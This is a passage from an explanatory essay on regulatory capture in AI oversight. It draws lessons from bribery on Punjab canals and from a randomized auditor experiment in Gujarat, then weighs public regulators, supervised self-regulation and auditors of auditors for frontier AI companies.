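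Governments already use discretion of this kind. Ramos recounts in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. No official sold a decision in that dispute, but it showed that officials can hurt a company they disagree with and may do so to weaken a safeguard.

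Punjab's ungated outlets reduced discretion by fixing each share of water in masonry. A law can also reduce discretion by applying automatically to any model above a stated size. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that simple measures such as computing power are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than judgements about what a model can do. But these measures go out of date. Early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, but developers have since relied more on later training and on computing power used while the model runs. The fixed outlets on Fordwah had the same weakness, because they delivered the wrong amounts once the canal bed had eroded.

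Information is harder to compare, because canal officials knew how much water was coming and the farmers didn't, whereas AI companies know far more than their regulators. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who see private evidence under individual contracts, and developers who can influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. The most thorough audit they define would rule out serious deception by the company, but in January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry one out.

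Companies could also influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. But the study did not cover private meetings or test whether the final rules followed anyone's advice. A company that officials already trust also may not need to cite much evidence.

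No research or reporting describes a market in AI regulators' jobs. But the AI industry can still reach regulators through politicians, and more directly than Indian farmers and contractors could. Their money reached politicians through engineers, while AI firms can legally give politicians money themselves. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. It also cites Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. The prospect of such a job could influence an official without any minister's involvement.

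Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The total is weak evidence of how common capture is, because newspapers don't report a random sample of what regulators do. The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to favour industry even when regulators are honest. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of environmental rules, where a single change could bring a few companies hundreds of millions of dollars. In an invented AI example, a weak rule saves five companies a billion dollars each and costs 340 million Americans an expected 20 dollars each. The public loses 6.8 billion dollars and the companies gain 5 billion, but few people will campaign over 20 dollars. The forty outlets that lost water on Fordwah were in a similar position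 to the public in this example.

Some groups that stand to lose from AI are well organised, though. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI may threaten. Like the large landowners at the tail of some Punjab channels, these groups can make officials listen. But they may want a regulator to protect their incomes from AI, which would not necessarily protect the public from danger.

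Most people at risk have no such allies. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents wanted stronger regulation in order to feel comfortable with AI. An analysis of the *New York Times* found that 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Members of the public do write to regulators, but busy officials may well pass over their shorter comments. Tran and colleagues left out 8,327 comments from individuals that ran to less than two pages, because earlier research suggested they would contain little of substance.

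### Differences that matter

A canal engineer could frighten farmers with a rumour about the reservoir because they couldn't check it. An AI regulator could hardly bluff a company about the company's own model, so this form of extortion is less likely. The regulator is more likely to defer to the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant companies with an interest in the outcome. It argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make regulatory capture more likely in AI.

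The Chishtian canals served thousands of farms, while perhaps half a dozen American companies build the most capable AI models. Having so few companies probably makes favouritism less likely and general laxity more likely. The engineer in Chishtian could bargain separately with dozens of villages, whereas rival companies would soon notice if a regulator approved one model too easily and held up another. They have no such reason to object to leniency that they all enjoy. A small group can also agree on a lobbying position easily, and each member can afford more lawyers than the regulator.

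A canal official rations water, so whatever one outlet takes is unavailable to another. An AI regulator mainly limits risk, and leniency may harm nobody until something goes wrong. The regulator therefore has less to sell from week to week, which makes a daily trade in favours less likely. But its superiors have no visible sign, like a dry field, that the rules have failed. They also have no standard equivalent to an outlet's authorised discharge, because experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

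*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) studies two cases in which people add to a shared harm instead of drawing on a shared supply. One is the trade in electronic waste, and the other is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, where the harm is faulty code. Ostrom's principles tended to appear where governance worked. Linux maintainers inspect each change before it goes in, and in 2021 the project banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and anyone can inspect the Linux code, unlike the leading AI companies' models. But the Linux example suggests that when the aim is to limit a harm, inspection has to come before release.

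Harm from AI may also be global or invisible. A farmer whose rice is dying knows that water is missing, even if he doesn't know why. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, and may live in a country whose government has no power over the developer. Complaints from farmers at the end of the canal restrained some officials in Punjab, but an AI regulator may hear very few complaints, which would make capture more likely.

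The most extreme risks are a partial exception, because a catastrophe could also kill the executives and officials who allowed it. Wade's village leaders were in a similar position, since they too had plots at the tail of the canal and suffered when it ran dry. But AI executives collect much more of the profit than other people do, and may accept risks that the public would refuse.

The most likely danger, then, is that regulators will sincerely come to see the risks as AI companies do, based on evidence the companies supplied. That would be harder to expose than bribery because it may not involve breaking any law.

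### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested one remedy for overseers who depend on the companies they check, though the companies were polluting factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports the experiment, which they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, the rules there had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who was supposed to measure emissions in three seasons. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, less than honest measurements would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were presumably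 making up the figures.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before and 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
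- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules showed that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. About 37 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 10 percent of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit attracts less attention than one who reports a figure far below it.

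Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported fewer readings as within the limit at plants that had not chosen or paid them. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest firms.

Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest audits would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

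The experiment cannot show which changes mattered most, because the treated plants got them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. A companion study found that government inspections were a much less efficient remedy. The regulator had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up, according to the researchers' report on the grants database Grantome.

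Gujarat's regulator approved the new audit rules in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the research. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. The J-PAL case study gives no later measurements of whether the audits stayed honest.

India's government issued national rules in August 2025 that also assign environmental auditors at random, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains. On 30 December, the environment ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

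### Would it work with half a dozen companies?

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues used the Gujarat experiment to argue that AI companies should not choose or directly pay their own auditors. They found similar problems in other fields. Car owners seek out lenient emissions testers, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

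Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If a plant is assigned one of 34 firms at random each year, it has about a 3 percent chance of getting the same one two years in a row, so an auditor gains little by pleasing the plant. With three evaluators, the chance is one in three. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety for specialist nonprofits and government institutes, and many of those organisations specialise. A lottery might send SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, to look for signs of deception, Apollo Research's speciality. A regulator could instead choose individual staff at random from a shared pool, or assign only the second team at random.

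A central fund would be easier to copy. A few rich companies could easily pay for it, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a large expansion of auditing. They also suggest insurers could pay, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. They don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

But changing who pays would not have made METR much more independent of Anthropic, which paid METR no fee but could still refuse it access. Evaluators also need a legal right of access. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the experiment sent no report in a given year. Some of those plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

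Repeat checks might work better on AI than on pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of a model if the company keeps the version the first team used. Judgements about a company's management are harder to repeat, and two honest teams may disagree. The checks should also be unannounced where possible. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

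### Who should watch the companies?

The Gujarat experiment supports a public regulator that can compel audits, choose the auditors and punish bad results. The canals show that those powers are not enough, since the Irrigation Department had plenty of power and its engineers took bribes for using it. Regulators can fail in rich countries too. The failures of the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore oil drilling, included falsified safety records and rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished it and divided its work among three new bodies, as *Regulatory Capture* recounts. Wade had similarly criticised putting construction and canal operation in one department.

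Critics of AI regulation fear that a central regulator would end up serving the companies. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that companies could steer safety rules to their own advantage. Ball makes a similar argument and adds that industries threatened by AI could capture the regulator too. Ball prefers government-authorised private certifiers. But Gujarat's old system relied on private auditors with government certificates, and they regularly lied because they needed business from the plants they audited. Private certifiers could avoid this problem only if someone other than the companies they certify chose and paid them.

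Self-regulation has a different weakness. Companies that write their own safety rules resemble head-enders deciding how much water to leave for the tail. OpenAI, for example, has published a blueprint for the federal rules that would govern it. Its advice may be good, since it knows the technology well, but the people its models could harm have no comparable role in drafting the blueprint. Nepal's head-enders limited how much water they took because they needed the tail-enders' labour every spring. AI companies need customers, but many of the people at risk are not customers and so have no business to withhold.

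The best reply is that the government can oversee an industry body. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes this arrangement, called supervised self-regulation, in which companies fund the body that makes the rules. The model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. Such a body could pay market salaries to hire experts whom governments struggle to attract. It could also require every company to test models before release, so that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. The paper accepts that companies might capture the body, but notes that they already lobby in private and that a formal process would give the government and outsiders a defined role.

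Wade's argument about trust on canals supports part of this reply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that if no AI developer gains by being the only one to abandon a safety rule, all of them can keep to it as long as each expects the others to. A shared body could give them that confidence. If a developer does gain by breaking the rule, the body has to be willing to punish one of its own members.

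FINRA's record is not encouraging. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critique of a similar proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. Tuch found only eighteen sanctions on investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or registered share offering, and called the system a failure. The critique also objects that member firms supplied $959 million of FINRA's regulatory revenue in 2024. That matters less than who appoints the staff and whether members can cut the budget, since plants also pay for the audits under Gujarat's reformed system. FINRA also has thousands of members, whereas an AI body might have six, each large enough to threaten to leave unless the law made membership compulsory.

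Giving people at risk a share of the votes would answer the head-ender objection more directly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes more public input into AI companies' decisions and wider ownership of their models. Guaranteed seats alone may not be enough, since farmers from the upper reaches still held more places on the executive committees of Orissa's water councils.

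A third approach is to have overseers check one another, as the engineering colleges checked Gujarat's auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They model it on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not.

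Extra overseers help only if they are independent of one another. Indian canal engineers had several ranks of superiors, but bribes passed up through those ranks, so each additional supervisor was another person to pay. AI overseers who all rely on data that one company selected could make the same mistake, and each might assume that another had checked the data. Extra overseers also help only if a company has to satisfy all of them. If it can pick one, as Gujarat's plants once could, the most lenient overseer will get the work.

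On this evidence, the strongest arrangement would be a public regulator with a legal right of access, evaluators chosen by the regulator and paid from a levy, and a separate body that repeats some of their tests. That body should answer to someone other than the regulator, such as the legislature, and be free to publish its disagreements. Nobody has tried this combination on AI companies. There are so few qualified evaluators that a government would have to train more before trying it.
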